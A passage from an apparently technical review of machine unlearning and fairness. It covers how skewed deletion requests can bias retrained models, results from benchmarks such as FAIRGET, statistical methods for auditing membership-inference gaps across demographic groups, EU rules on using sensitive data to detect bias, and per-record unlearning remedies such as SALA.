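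The evidence on income and education is weaker. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to request deletion, and *Unlearning Under Imbalance* also predicts differences by economic status and education. But the research behind this prediction is mostly about privacy in general. For example, Epstein and Quinn (2020), in *Markers of Online Privacy Marginalization*, studied how US social media users protect their privacy, which is different from requesting deletion.

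Other privacy research gives mixed evidence on whether income might affect who requests deletion. Data & Society's *How Technology Experiences and Resources Vary by Socioeconomic Status, Race, and Ethnicity* found that most people in US households with incomes below $20,000 a year knew about the risks to their privacy, but many said it would be hard to get the tools to protect themselves. That could lead poorer people to make fewer requests. However, *Digital Inequality Through the Lens of Self-Disclosure* found that neither socioeconomic status nor demographics significantly predicted whether people used account security features. A skew by income or education is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured, whereas a skew by age or country is well supported.

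### How retraining can create a bias

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict from a photograph whether a person is wealthy. The training data covers 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people, and half of each group is wealthy. Because age is unrelated to wealth in this data, the model should predict "wealthy" equally often for both groups when given photographs of new people.

Now 450 of the 500 wealthy older people ask for deletion, and the developer retrains the model without them. Only 50 of the remaining 550 older people are wealthy, or 9%. If the new model's guesses follow the data, it will call older strangers wealthy far less often than younger ones, although nothing about older people has changed. The bias depends on how many wealthy older people leave:

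| Share of wealthy older people deleted | Older people left who are wealthy | Younger people who are wealthy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 40.9 |

The gap appears because the requests are related to wealth as well as age. If half of all older people had their data deleted regardless of wealth, about half of those remaining would still be wealthy. The model would have fewer older people to learn from, but the remaining data would not make older people look poorer.

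Because this developer retrained from scratch, the whole gap comes from the missing data. An approximate method adds its own error, which can widen the gap or hide it.

### An early test with half of a group removed

Zhang and colleagues ran an early experiment on unlearning and fairness with three datasets: census records for predicting income, a bank's marketing records, and criminal records for predicting reoffending. They divided people by sex, race or age into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, then deleted half the records of one group or the other. They used five combinations of dataset and characteristic, which gave ten cases.

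They compared three ways of handling the deletions in a small neural network: full retraining, SISA (which retrains only the affected shards) and AmnesiacML. AmnesiacML is an approximate method that stores the weight changes made by each training batch and later subtracts the changes made by any batch that contained deleted records.

Their main fairness measure was disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. A value of 1 means the rates are equal. If a model predicts a high income for 10% of women and 20% of men, its disparate impact is 0.5.

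Retraining changed fairness only slightly, and AmnesiacML gave similar results. Based on the wealth example, we would expect this if the researchers picked the deleted half at random within each group, because the share of high earners among the remaining men or women would stay about the same. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect when requests also depend on the attribute the model predicts.

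SISA came closest to equal rates in nine of the ten cases, but only with a version that places the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards. A developer would have to know before training which group would make the requests. Full retraining and SISA both remove the deleted data completely, so SISA's advantage must come from its different way of training. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. Even before any deletions, SISA was up to ten percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model on the two larger datasets.

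Zhang and colleagues also deleted between 1% and 20% of records at random from the whole dataset. This had no clear effect on fairness with any of the three methods, so an evaluation that uses only random forget sets would probably miss the problem.

### FAIRGET: fictitious people, balanced before deletion

*Unlearning Under Imbalance* introduces FAIRGET, a benchmark of 4,000 fictitious people with 40,000 images and about 225,000 questions and answers. The researchers generated more than 450,000 faces, used a classifier to estimate each one's age, gender and ethnicity, and kept a balanced selection. They then gave each person a name, home, job, income, political leaning and other details, following rules meant to avoid unwanted links between these details and appearance. For instance, political leaning was assigned at random to everyone over 14.

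They trained two models that take both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on half of the people and kept the other half to test fairness. They tested on the second half because a model that has memorised someone's politics can answer correctly whatever associations it has learned about that person's group. For people it wasn't trained on, it has to guess from appearance.

The forget set contains 10%, 50% or 90% of one group, such as right-wing men, adults with low net worth, single Asian people or tall women. Like the wealthy older people in the example, these groups combine a visible characteristic with an attribute the model has to predict. In another setting, 75% of the forget set comes from one group and the rest comes evenly from all groups.

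The fairness measure is demographic parity, which requires a model to predict an attribute equally often inside and outside a group. The benchmark reports the size of any departure from this:

parity gap = |Pr[predicts "single" | Asian] − Pr[predicts "single" | not Asian]|.

If a model classifies 20% of Asian strangers and 50% of other strangers as single, the parity gap is 30 percentage points. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't indicate which group the model classifies as single more often.

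The researchers removed half of one group at a time, for four groups and two models, which gives eight comparisons. Retraining increased the parity gap in seven of them. The average gap rose from 4.8 points in the original models to 16.9 in the retrained ones.

### Results by severity

The most complete results by severity are for single Asian people and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set. "I don't know" training teaches the model to give that answer about forgotten people, and SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimization. The first three numeric columns of the table show the percentage of questions about forgotten people that the model still answered correctly, and the last three show the parity gap in points.

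| Model | Correct, 10% deleted | Correct, 50% deleted | Correct, 90% deleted | Parity gap, 10% deleted | Parity gap, 50% deleted | Parity gap, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Retrained | 24.7 | 20.5 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 29.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 53.7 | 31.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Gradient difference | 52.6 | 46.8 | 43.4 | 21.4 | 4.6 | 11.8 |
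| "I don't know" training | 45.3 | 56.8 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Random labels | 49.0 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 21.5 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 44.7 | 43.6 | 36.7 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

None of the five approximate methods removed as much information about the deleted people as retraining did. When 90% of the group was deleted, the retrained model answered 17% of questions about those people correctly, through guesses and general patterns. The models produced by the approximate methods answered between 32% and 45% correctly.

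The membership test also showed incomplete forgetting. It measures how well the model's confidence in its answers separates forgotten records from retained ones. An AUC above 0.5 means that forgotten records look less like training data than retained ones do, so a higher AUC is better, up to the retrained model's value. The retrained model's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.62 to 0.64 as the deleted share grew, while the approximate methods stayed between 0.48 and 0.56. SimNPO came closest to the retrained model at every level but remained well below it.

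Most methods also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. After 90% of the group was deleted, the model treated with gradient ascent could answer only 44% of questions about retained people, compared with 69% for the retrained model. The other four methods scored between 58% and 64%.

The parity gaps of the approximate methods didn't follow those of retraining. With 10% deleted, gradient difference and random labels produced gaps of more than 21 points, over twice the retrained model's. With 90% deleted, all five methods had much smaller gaps than the retrained model. Testing a method at one deletion level could therefore mislead readers about how it behaves at another.

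Small differences between these gaps mean little. The original models were trained on balanced data, yet their gaps ranged from 0.8 to 9.1 points across the four groups. The retrained model's gap was also smaller with 50% deleted than with 10%, whereas the wealth example predicts a steady rise. The jump to 29.6 points is harder to attribute to chance.

The bias can still be large when the forget set includes requests from other groups. When right-wing men made up 75% of the forget set, SimNPO's parity gap in Qwen was 20.2 points, compared with 6.6 points when the set contained half of the right-wing men and no one else. The two sets differed in size, so the mixture may not have caused the increase.

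### A small gap can come from poor unlearning

A model that has forgotten very little keeps the balance between groups that it had before deletion. In the eight comparisons where half of a group was deleted, the parity gap averaged 8.2 points after SimNPO and 16.9 after retraining. But the SimNPO models still answered 39% of questions about people in the deleted data correctly, while the retrained models answered 18% and the original models 70%. Some of SimNPO's apparent fairness probably comes from information it should have removed.

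A model can also have a small parity gap because it performs badly for every group. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has no gap. When the researchers used "I don't know" training to remove half of the adults with low net worth from Qwen, the parity gap fell to 0.04 points, but accuracy on retained people fell from 67% to 17%.

### Should unlearning reproduce the retrained model's bias?

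With 90% of single Asian people deleted, the parity gap rose from 4.6 points in the original model to 29.6 in the retrained reference because of the missing data, but only to 5.5 with SimNPO. The 24.1-point difference between SimNPO and the reference is an error if the goal is to match the reference, but an improvement if the goal is equal treatment.

FAIRGET combines the two goals into one score, the average distance from six targets, so lower is better. Five of the targets are the retrained reference's results on the membership test and on four measures of how well a model answers questions about forgotten and retained people. The sixth is a parity gap of zero. In the case above, even perfect retraining would score 4.9 because of its parity gap alone, while SimNPO scored 8.75. A smaller parity gap can offset incomplete forgetting, so the average is a poor test of whether a developer has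 honoured a deletion request.

One argument for matching the retrained reference is that the people who left asked for the model to behave as if it had never used their data. In the wealth example, the estimate that half of older people are wealthy came largely from the data of people who have since withdrawn. If an unlearned model still gives that estimate, an auditor can't easily tell whether the deleted data still influences it.

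A parity gap of zero is also not always the right target. It is reasonable in FAIRGET because the researchers built the population to be balanced. But if 30% of older people and 10% of younger people in a real country own their homes outright, an accurate model will predict outright ownership more often for older people. Forcing the gap to zero would make its predictions worse for at least one group.

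The first argument for a fairness target is that an older person who never gave the company any data can be wrongly judged poor because other older people exercised their legal right to deletion. The pattern the retrained model learned is also false, since it reflects who asked for deletion rather than a change in the world. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a system may violate anti-discrimination law, and a deletion request doesn't require a developer to treat the group's remaining members worse.

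The objection that a fair model must have kept information from deleted records also does not always hold, because a developer could learn the true share of wealthy older people from a census. Knowing that share is different from retaining information about what one person owned.

These arguments support using each standard for a different purpose. The retrained reference is the better test of whether a model has forgotten particular records. Accuracy about the real population, together with whatever equality the model's use requires, is the better target for how the model treats new people. Corrective methods such as FAUN, proposed in FAIRGET, are designed to meet both standards at once.

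### Requests that respond to other requests

FAIRGET fixes its forget set in advance, but people may react to earlier deletions or act together. Cianfarani and Cohen call requests adaptive if they depend on how the model has changed since deletions began, and collective if they draw on knowledge of the whole training set. For example, someone who asks for deletion after an updated model starts repeating their personal details is making an adaptive request, while members of a novelists' guild who vote to withdraw their books together are making collective ones.

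Cianfarani and Cohen cite work showing that SISA's guarantees fail when deletion requests are adaptive, meaning that people choose them in response to earlier updates. This matters because SISA had the best fairness results in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

Cianfarani and Cohen analyse the most damage that coordinated requesters can do, even when the developer retrains perfectly. In their simplified task, everyone in a subgroup has the same correct label, so a model trained on one member gets them all right. Deletions therefore do no harm until the last member of a subgroup is removed, after which the model has to guess for the whole subgroup.

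In a simple example, two subgroups each make up half of the population, and the number of training records from each varies by chance around the same average. Requesters can delete up to that average number of records. About three quarters of the time, at least one subgroup is small enough to delete completely. Coordinated requesters know which one it is and delete it. Requesters without that knowledge pick a subgroup blindly and succeed about half of the time. Deleting a whole subgroup makes the model guess for half of the population, which adds 25 percentage points of error. The expected added error is therefore 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 points with coordination and 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points without it, a ratio of 1.5.

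A small group is vulnerable when most deletion requests come from it, because a few requests can remove all its records. In FAIRGET, a group's members differ in politics or wealth, so the model's predictions about them can change long before all their records are deleted.

Cianfarani and Cohen then tested different request patterns on classifiers trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They deleted 9,000 images in batches of 1,000 and retrained after each batch. Random deletion left test accuracy at 83.2%. Deleting the images with the highest estimated Shapley values, a measure of how much each image contributes to accuracy, left it at 81.6%. When they recalculated those values after every batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

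This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, since few real requesters could calculate such values. Two more realistic patterns had much less effect under retraining. One deleted the images in order of how confidently the model classified them, starting with the most confident, and the other started with those most exposed to a membership test. Both left accuracy fairly close to where random deletion left it. All these figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether some classes suffered more than others.

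When Cianfarani and Cohen used SCRUB instead of retraining, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all under most request patterns. They suggest that SCRUB may be more resistant to adaptive requests. But retraining on the images left by the most damaging pattern gave only 62.7% accuracy, so a model that stays far more accurate after the same deletions may still retain information from the deleted images.

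## How should an auditor compare groups?

An unlearning method treats groups unequally if it leaves the model further from the retrained reference for some groups than for others. Groups also differ in ways unrelated to unlearning, so an auditor has to compare the unlearned model's results for each group with the reference's results for the same group. This is hard for small groups because they have few records to test, and the law may restrict the use of group labels.

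### A procedure in six steps

1. Fix the groups, the tests and the size of gap that counts as a failure before seeing any results. Some records always do badly by chance, and an auditor who chooses groups afterwards can draw one around them.
2. Build three forget sets of equal size: random records, real records from the rare group, and the random records with one detail swapped for a rare value. The third set is the canary test that Wei and colleagues used to isolate the effect of the rare value.
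3. Apply the unlearning method to each set, and train a reference without that set.
4. Within each group, score forgotten and retained records separately. Run membership tests on the forgotten records, and measure accuracy and confidence on the retained ones. Also measure accuracy on people from the group who were never in the training data.
5. Subtract the reference's score for the same group, and keep the sign. For a membership test, a positive gap means under-unlearning and a negative one means over-forgetting.
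6. Report the group with the largest gap in either direction, its uncertainty, and the results for every other group.

Training models takes most of the computation. If the rare records are already in the training data, the three forget sets need at least four fully trained models: the original, a second original trained on the swapped records, and two reference models, one of which the random and swapped sets share. Because the swapped-value test needs a second original, it evaluates an unlearning method, not the particular model that a company has deployed.

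The group with the worst results on forgotten records may not be the one with the worst results on retained records, so an auditor should report both. Averaging across retained groups can also hide differences between them. When Haruna and colleagues erased the label "young woman" from CLIP, performance shifted to older women, but an average over the retained groups would not show which group had gained.

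The choice of attack can also change which people look exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compared variants of one attack that used a classifier's top one, three or ten output scores. The top-three and top-ten variants shared more detections with each other than with the top-one variant. A group that looks safe under one attack may therefore be exposed to another. Running several attacks helps, but if each has a 1% false positive rate, counting a record as detected when any of three attacks flags it can raise the rate to as much as 3%.

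### Why raw attack success misleads

An early study of groups and membership inference, *Privacy for All* (2020), defined the disparity between two groups as

An auditor can compare groups by calculating the difference in how often the attack flags members of the training data from each group: Pr[attack flags the record | member of the training data, group A] − Pr[attack flags the record | member of the training data, group B].

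If an attack flags 60% of the Welsh recordings in the training data and 50% of the English ones, the disparity is ten percentage points. This measure ignores false alarms, so an attack that flags nearly every Welsh recording, whether or not it was in the training data, would produce a large disparity without revealing which ones were. After unlearning, the flagged share also combines what the model kept from the deleted records with anything else that makes them look like training data.

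Suppose an auditor gets these AUCs for three groups of speakers:

| Group | Unlearned model | Retrained reference | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.56 | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| Welsh | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| Cornish | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.12 |

Compared with the reference, the method removed almost exactly the right amount for the Welsh speakers and too little for the English speakers, and it over-forgot the Cornish recordings by twice as much as it under-forgot the English ones. An auditor who looked only at the unlearned model would conclude that the Welsh speakers are the most exposed and the Cornish speakers are perfectly safe. But the reference also scores 0.61 on the Welsh recordings without having trained on them, perhaps because they are clearer than the comparison recordings.

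The table gives a real case from Cosma and Finke's tabular experiments. It shows how often a loss-based attack was right with their smallest forget set, which was 1% of the data or ten records, whichever was larger. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | After fine-tuning | Retrained reference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 |
| Heart Disease | 57.0% | 52.0% | +5.0 |
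| Breast Cancer | 56.0% | 56.0% | 0.0 |
| Adult Income | 49.4% | 49.3% | +0.1 |

On German Credit, this attack was no more successful after fine-tuning than after full retraining, although the dataset looks by far the worst. The 70% probably reflects which ten people were in the forget set, since the figure for the retrained reference fell to 53.7% with 40 people and 47.3% with 80.

An auditor can also subtract too much by treating a group's score before unlearning as its natural level of difficulty. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), minority subgroups were consistently easier to attack across all the datasets, without any unlearning. At least part of that excess may be a real trace of training, so an auditor shouldn't subtract it. The original model's score still belongs in the results, because comparing it with the score after unlearning shows how much of the trace the method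 removed.

For comparing groups, the plain difference in AUC is safer than PrivLeak, which exaggerates the gap for a group whose reference AUC is low.

### How an average can hide fifty people

Suppose the forget set has 1,000 records. A membership test has an AUC of 0.51 on 950 of them and 0.75 on the 50 that come from a small group. If the auditor compares every forgotten record with the same pool of non-members, each record contributes the same number of pairs, so the overall AUC is simply the weighted average:

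(950 × 0.51 + 50 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 0.522.

For the 50, the test ranks a forgotten record above a never-seen one three times out of four, yet the overall AUC is 0.52, which is close to guessing. If everyone in the forget set had an AUC of 0.51, the overall figure would be only 0.012 lower.

The shared pool is often the wrong comparison, although it keeps the arithmetic simple. For example, a speech recogniser's loss might average 0.5 on English recordings it has never seen. On Welsh recordings, its loss might average 0.8 if it trained on them and 1.5 if it didn't. If losses vary little around these averages, nearly every Welsh recording has a higher loss than nearly every English non-member, whether or not the model trained on it. The Welsh AUC will then be close to zero in both the unlearned model and the reference, so the signed gap will be close to zero even if the model has forgotten nothing.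 Each group therefore needs its own non-members. The group AUCs will no longer average to the overall AUC, but the auditor doesn't need them to.

### How many records does a comparison need?

When an AUC is near 0.5 and the test uses n members and n non-members, its standard error is about

√(1/(6n)).

This gives 0.018 for a group with 500 of each and 0.091 for a group with 20 of each. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.018² + 0.091²) ≈ 0.093. An observed gap of 0.10 is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. The 95% interval runs from −0.08 to +0.28, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one.

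An auditor would need about 180 members and 180 non-members from the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10. If no more members exist, adding non-members still helps. With 20 forgotten Welsh recordings and 500 never-seen ones, the standard error falls from 0.091 to 0.066.

These figures treat the two AUCs as independent, which is appropriate for comparing groups. When the auditor compares the unlearned model with its reference, both models score the same records, so some of the sampling error cancels. The auditor can estimate the remaining error by resampling people with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing the gap each time. The auditor should resample people rather than recordings, because ten recordings of one speaker carry less information than one recording from each of ten speakers.

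A clean result from a small group is also weak evidence. Suppose an attack detects none of a group's 20 forgotten records. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of seeing no detections is (1 − p)^20, which is still 5% when p is 14%. The result therefore rules out only rates above 14% at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 records with no detections. Measuring a low false positive rate also takes enough non-members. With 20 non-members, the lowest nonzero rate an auditor can observe is 5%, so "detections at a 1% false positive rate" has no clear meaning for such a group.

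### Many groups, and groups within groups

An audit soon involves many comparisons. Five groups, two kinds of record (forgotten and retained), three forget sets and three tests make 90 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect four or five false alarms even when the method treats every group alike.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 90 comparisons, the gap between the groups of 500 and 20 must reach 0.32 rather than 0.18 to be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/90, the second with 2 × 5%/90 and so on. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Cosma and Finke applied this correction to 24 comparisons between pairs of unlearning methods. No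 pair differed significantly on the membership test or on their two main internal measures, but fine-tuning and SCRUB preserved accuracy on retained records better than gradient ascent and NegGrad+ did.

Any correction for multiple comparisons makes a small group's leak easier to miss. An auditor can reduce this problem by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and treating other findings as tentative until checked on new records. Publishing confidence intervals also helps, because a non-significant result for a group of 20 is almost no evidence that its members are safe.

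Reporting the worst group creates a similar problem. If an audit covers ten groups, each with 20 members and 20 non-members, and the model leaks nothing about any of them, the worst group's AUC will still be at least 0.17 away from 0.5 half the time. An alarming result for the worst group needs a second test on fresh records before anyone acts on it.

Testing one characteristic at a time can miss harm where characteristics combine. Suppose four groups of equal size have these signed gaps:

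| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Younger | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The average gap is zero for women, for men, for older people and for younger people, even though the method failed for all four combinations of sex and age. But testing every combination can leave few people in each group. Four languages, five age bands and two sexes make 40 groups, so 1,000 deletion requests would average only 25 people per group. The auditor can choose in advance a few combinations where there is reason to expect harm, or use a mixed-effects model. The model estimates each group's result as an overall average plus a deviation, and pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. That reduces noise, but it can also make a small group with a serious leak look ordinary, so the auditor should report the unadjusted figures as well.

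### More runs or more people?

Repeating an experiment with different random seeds shows how much the result varies between training runs, but it doesn't add people. Testing 20 Welsh speakers with ten seeds gives 200 scores from only 20 speakers, and an auditor who enters 200 into the formula will be far too confident. The German Credit figure of 70% was already an average over ten seeds, but all ten runs used the same forget set, so averaging couldn't remove the effect of who happened to be in it.

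Cosma and Finke dealt with a similar problem in their main analysis. They had 100 runs for each combination of method and forget-set size, ten on each of ten datasets, and used a mixed-effects model so that runs on the same dataset would not count as independent evidence. They warn that with only ten datasets, such a model can overstate significance. Their practice of starting the original model and its reference from the same random weights is also worth copying, because it reduces how much of the difference between them comes from the starting point.

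Pooling deletion batches increases a group's sample size, provided each batch contains different people. Wang and colleagues tested their membership score, IAM, on random deletions by removing 500 records at a time and averaging over repeated runs. If a group supplies 20 records to each batch, 25 batches would provide 500 records from that group, and the standard error could fall from 0.091 to 0.018.

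The auditor should calculate the gap within each batch and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of the group's records. Calculating one AUC from all the raw losses would mix losses from models whose overall loss levels differ. Each batch should also have its own non-members, because if the auditor used the same 20 every time, the standard error would stay above 0.06 no matter how many batches there were. The most demanding part is producing a separate reference for every batch. Because a later deletion can weaken an earlier one, the auditor should test the early batches again at the end.

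### Testing a whole subset at once

*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a test that needs neither a retrained reference model nor a shadow model. The test evaluates a set of records as a whole instead of each record separately. The auditor needs the forgotten subset and, for comparison, a set of retained records and a set of records the model never saw.

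For each set, the auditor collects the network's activations (the numbers it computes for each record), splits the records into two random halves and pairs them up. The test then measures the statistical dependence between the halves with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion:

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Here n is the number of records in each half. K holds the similarity between every two records in the first half, L does the same for the second, H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the result. Reshuffling the pairs 200 times gives a distribution of values for each set. The forgotten subset passes if its distribution is closer to the never-seen set's than to the retained set's.

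The researchers removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and tested 100 subsets of 1,000 forgotten images for each method. Unroll is an approximate method designed to reverse the forgotten records' effect on the weights.

| Model | Subsets that passed | Membership attack success | Accuracy on forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94% | 0.30 | 93.3% |
| Random labels | 83% | 0.29 | 98.6% |
| SalUn | 52% | 0.29 | 98.5% |
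| Unroll | 4% | 0.30 | 99.2% |

A simple confidence-based attack gave nearly the same result for all four models, while the subset test separated them clearly. But passing the subset test doesn't mean that a model matches the retrained model. The model unlearned with random labels passed on most subsets, yet its accuracy on the forgotten images was five points higher than the retrained model's. A single failure doesn't prove much either, since the retrained model itself failed on 6% of subsets, and on 13% when the researchers used the network's final outputs instead of the layer before.

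This test is also less reliable for small groups. The researchers used retrained models to measure how well it distinguished retained subsets from removed ones. They scored it with F1, which is 1 when there are no misses or false alarms. For one CIFAR-10 network with 5% of the data removed, F1 was 0.87 with subsets of 400 images and 0.99 with subsets of 2,000. For another network with 20% removed, the scores at those sizes were 0.45 and 0.79. A group with 20 forgotten records is far smaller than any subset they tested.

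Zhang and colleagues also tested only random subsets, which demographic groups are not. They attribute the signal to training, which links records through the weights they helped to set. But reshuffling breaks any link between particular pairs, so the HSIC value, averaged over all possible shuffles, depends only on how widely the activations are spread within each half. Welsh recordings might be more spread out than English ones whether or not the model trained on them. An auditor testing Welsh speakers would therefore need retained and never-seen Welsh recordings for comparison, and should first check that the test works on a small retrained model. Zhang and colleagues add that the test may respond to general damage to the model, not only to deliberate unlearning.

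### When nobody can afford the reference

The best substitute for a membership test must be set up before training. The developer keeps a random sample of Welsh recordings out of the training data. The auditor later picks a random sample of the Welsh recordings used in training, and the developer unlearns them. The two samples differ only by chance, so the auditor knows that a reference model trained on neither would have an expected AUC of 0.5 and doesn't need to train one.

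This design has limits. People who actually ask for deletion aren't a random sample, so the result applies to the method and not to them. Setting recordings aside also does the most harm where data is already scarce. The design has no baseline for retained records, so it can't show whether a fall in Welsh accuracy comes from the missing data or from the method.

Building the full reference for a language model may not require repeating pretraining. Wei and colleagues defined theirs as the same pretrained model fine-tuned again without the forget set. If the personal data entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat just that stage, which takes far less compute than pretraining.

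An auditor can also use a shadow model trained earlier for another purpose. For IAM, Wang and colleagues audited LLaMA-2 with CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a different design and different training data. The audit separated removed news articles from retained ones with an AUC of 0.94. But CroissantLLM was trained on English and French text, so it would probably predict all Hindi records badly. The audited model would then seem to have kept a lot of information about those records, even if it had learned its Hindi from other people's data. A shadow model for a group audit has to predict each group's records about as well as the missing reference would.

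Measures that use only the unlearned model are hard to compare between groups. Cosma and Finke's similarity rank is one such measure. It compares a forgotten record's nearest retained neighbour with those of retained records. Differences between datasets accounted for 89% of the variation in this rank. If groups differ as datasets do, a rank of 0.6 for one group and 0.5 for another may reflect the structure of their data. Comparing one group's rank before and after unlearning is more informative than comparing the ranks of two groups.

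| Test | Access to the model | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the reference | Confidence scores | One reference for each forget set |
| Random sample set aside | Confidence scores | None, but planned before training |
| IAM | Confidence scores from the original and unlearned models | At least one shadow model |
| Subset test | Activations or final outputs | None |
| Similarity rank | Activations | None |

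If none of these is possible, the auditor can still publish each group's results before and after unlearning. Those figures show what changed, but not how much of the change was right. Low attack success alone is no substitute, since it may reflect a weak attack rather than real forgetting, a problem Sun and colleagues call "illusory forgetting".

### Who can run the audit?

The developer has the training data, the weights and the means to retrain, but it also has an interest in the result. An outside auditor needs much of the same access. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the verifier receives the training data and both the original and the unlearned model. Members of the public can usually test only their own records, often through a service that returns text without confidence scores, and they can't tell whether their group did worse than others.

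An auditor still needs to test the model when a developer provides logs as proof that it ran an unlearning procedure. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a developer can fake such evidence without changing the model. Even a genuine log shows only that the procedure ran, and an approximate method can run as designed and still leave much of a record's influence in place.

Auditing a deletion also conflicts with carrying it out, because the auditor needs the recording to test whether a model has forgotten it, but the company is supposed to erase it. The auditor could avoid this conflict by simulating requests with records that nobody has asked to delete, or with recordings from volunteers. For the subset test, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could prepare the comparison records and require the developer to include them in training, or that the auditor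 could archive records supplied by the developer.

### The law on group labels

An auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and health. Age, sex and language aren't on the list, although a person's language can reveal their ethnic origin. Many companies don't hold labels for these attributes.

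In July 2026, the EU let more organisations use this data to look for bias. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to do this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text does so.

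Article 4a sets six conditions, all of which apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
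- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Under the first condition, a developer would have to explain why the swapped-value test and benchmarks of fictitious people aren't enough before using real labels. The fourth appears to stop a company from giving the labels to an outside auditor, which makes independent audits harder. The auditor could write the code, have the company run it and receive only the totals for each group, but would then have to trust the company's labels. Totals for very small groups can still identify people. The fifth makes it harder to repeat an audit after later deletions, because the labels may be gone by then.

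The regulation doesn't mention unlearning, so it is also unclear how far uneven unlearning counts as bias under these rules. For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4a covers biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A speech recogniser that becomes worse for one ethnic group could fit that description. Anyone arguing that it is also bias when one group's deleted records remain easier to detect would have to rely on the fundamental right to data protection.

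Article 4a doesn't require those other providers and deployers to look for bias. The AI Act does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but that duty doesn't apply yet. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The GDPR may also change. EU member states agreed their position on a separate package of data-law amendments on 21 October 2026, but the package was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org.

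## What makes forgetting more even across groups?

The most direct remedy gives every record its own target, so that unlearning acts most strongly on the records furthest from their targets. Other remedies correct the biased predictions that skewed requests can cause, or set the same limit on leakage for every record. None of the experiments below tested whether a remedy narrows the leakage gap between small and large groups.

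### A separate target for every record

When Hayes and colleagues chose a separate stopping point for unlearning each record, the loss on many records kept rising after they were dropped from the process. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* introduces SALA (sample-grained likelihoods alignment), which also brings a record's loss back down if it rises too far. A developer adds SALA to an existing unlearning method.

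SALA uses the same two bell curves as a likelihood-ratio attack. For each record, it needs the average and standard deviation of the signal in models that trained on the record, and in models that never did. A forgotten record's target is the never-seen curve, and a retained record's target is the trained-on curve. The distance from the target is

z = (signal − target average) / target standard deviation,

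and SALA adds a penalty proportional to z² to the loss that the unlearning method minimises.

In the earlier forget set of nine English recordings and one Welsh one, each English signal is 1 above the never-seen average and the Welsh signal is 4 above it. The pull on a signal is proportional to z, so if the standard deviation is always 1, the pull is four times as strong for the Welsh recording as for each English one. SALA also gives extra weight to hard records, whose two averages are furthest apart. At the default setting this triples the pull, so if only the Welsh recording counts as hard, its pull is 12 times as strong as that on each English recording. If a signal drops below the never-seen average, z becomes negative and the penalty pushes the signal back up, which counters over-forgetting.

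If every signal exactly matched its target average, the results would vary less than those of retrained models. SALA therefore shifts each target by a random amount, up to 1.8 standard deviations either way. It stops when 95% of the records in each of the forgotten, retained and hard sets have signals within two standard deviations of their shifted targets.

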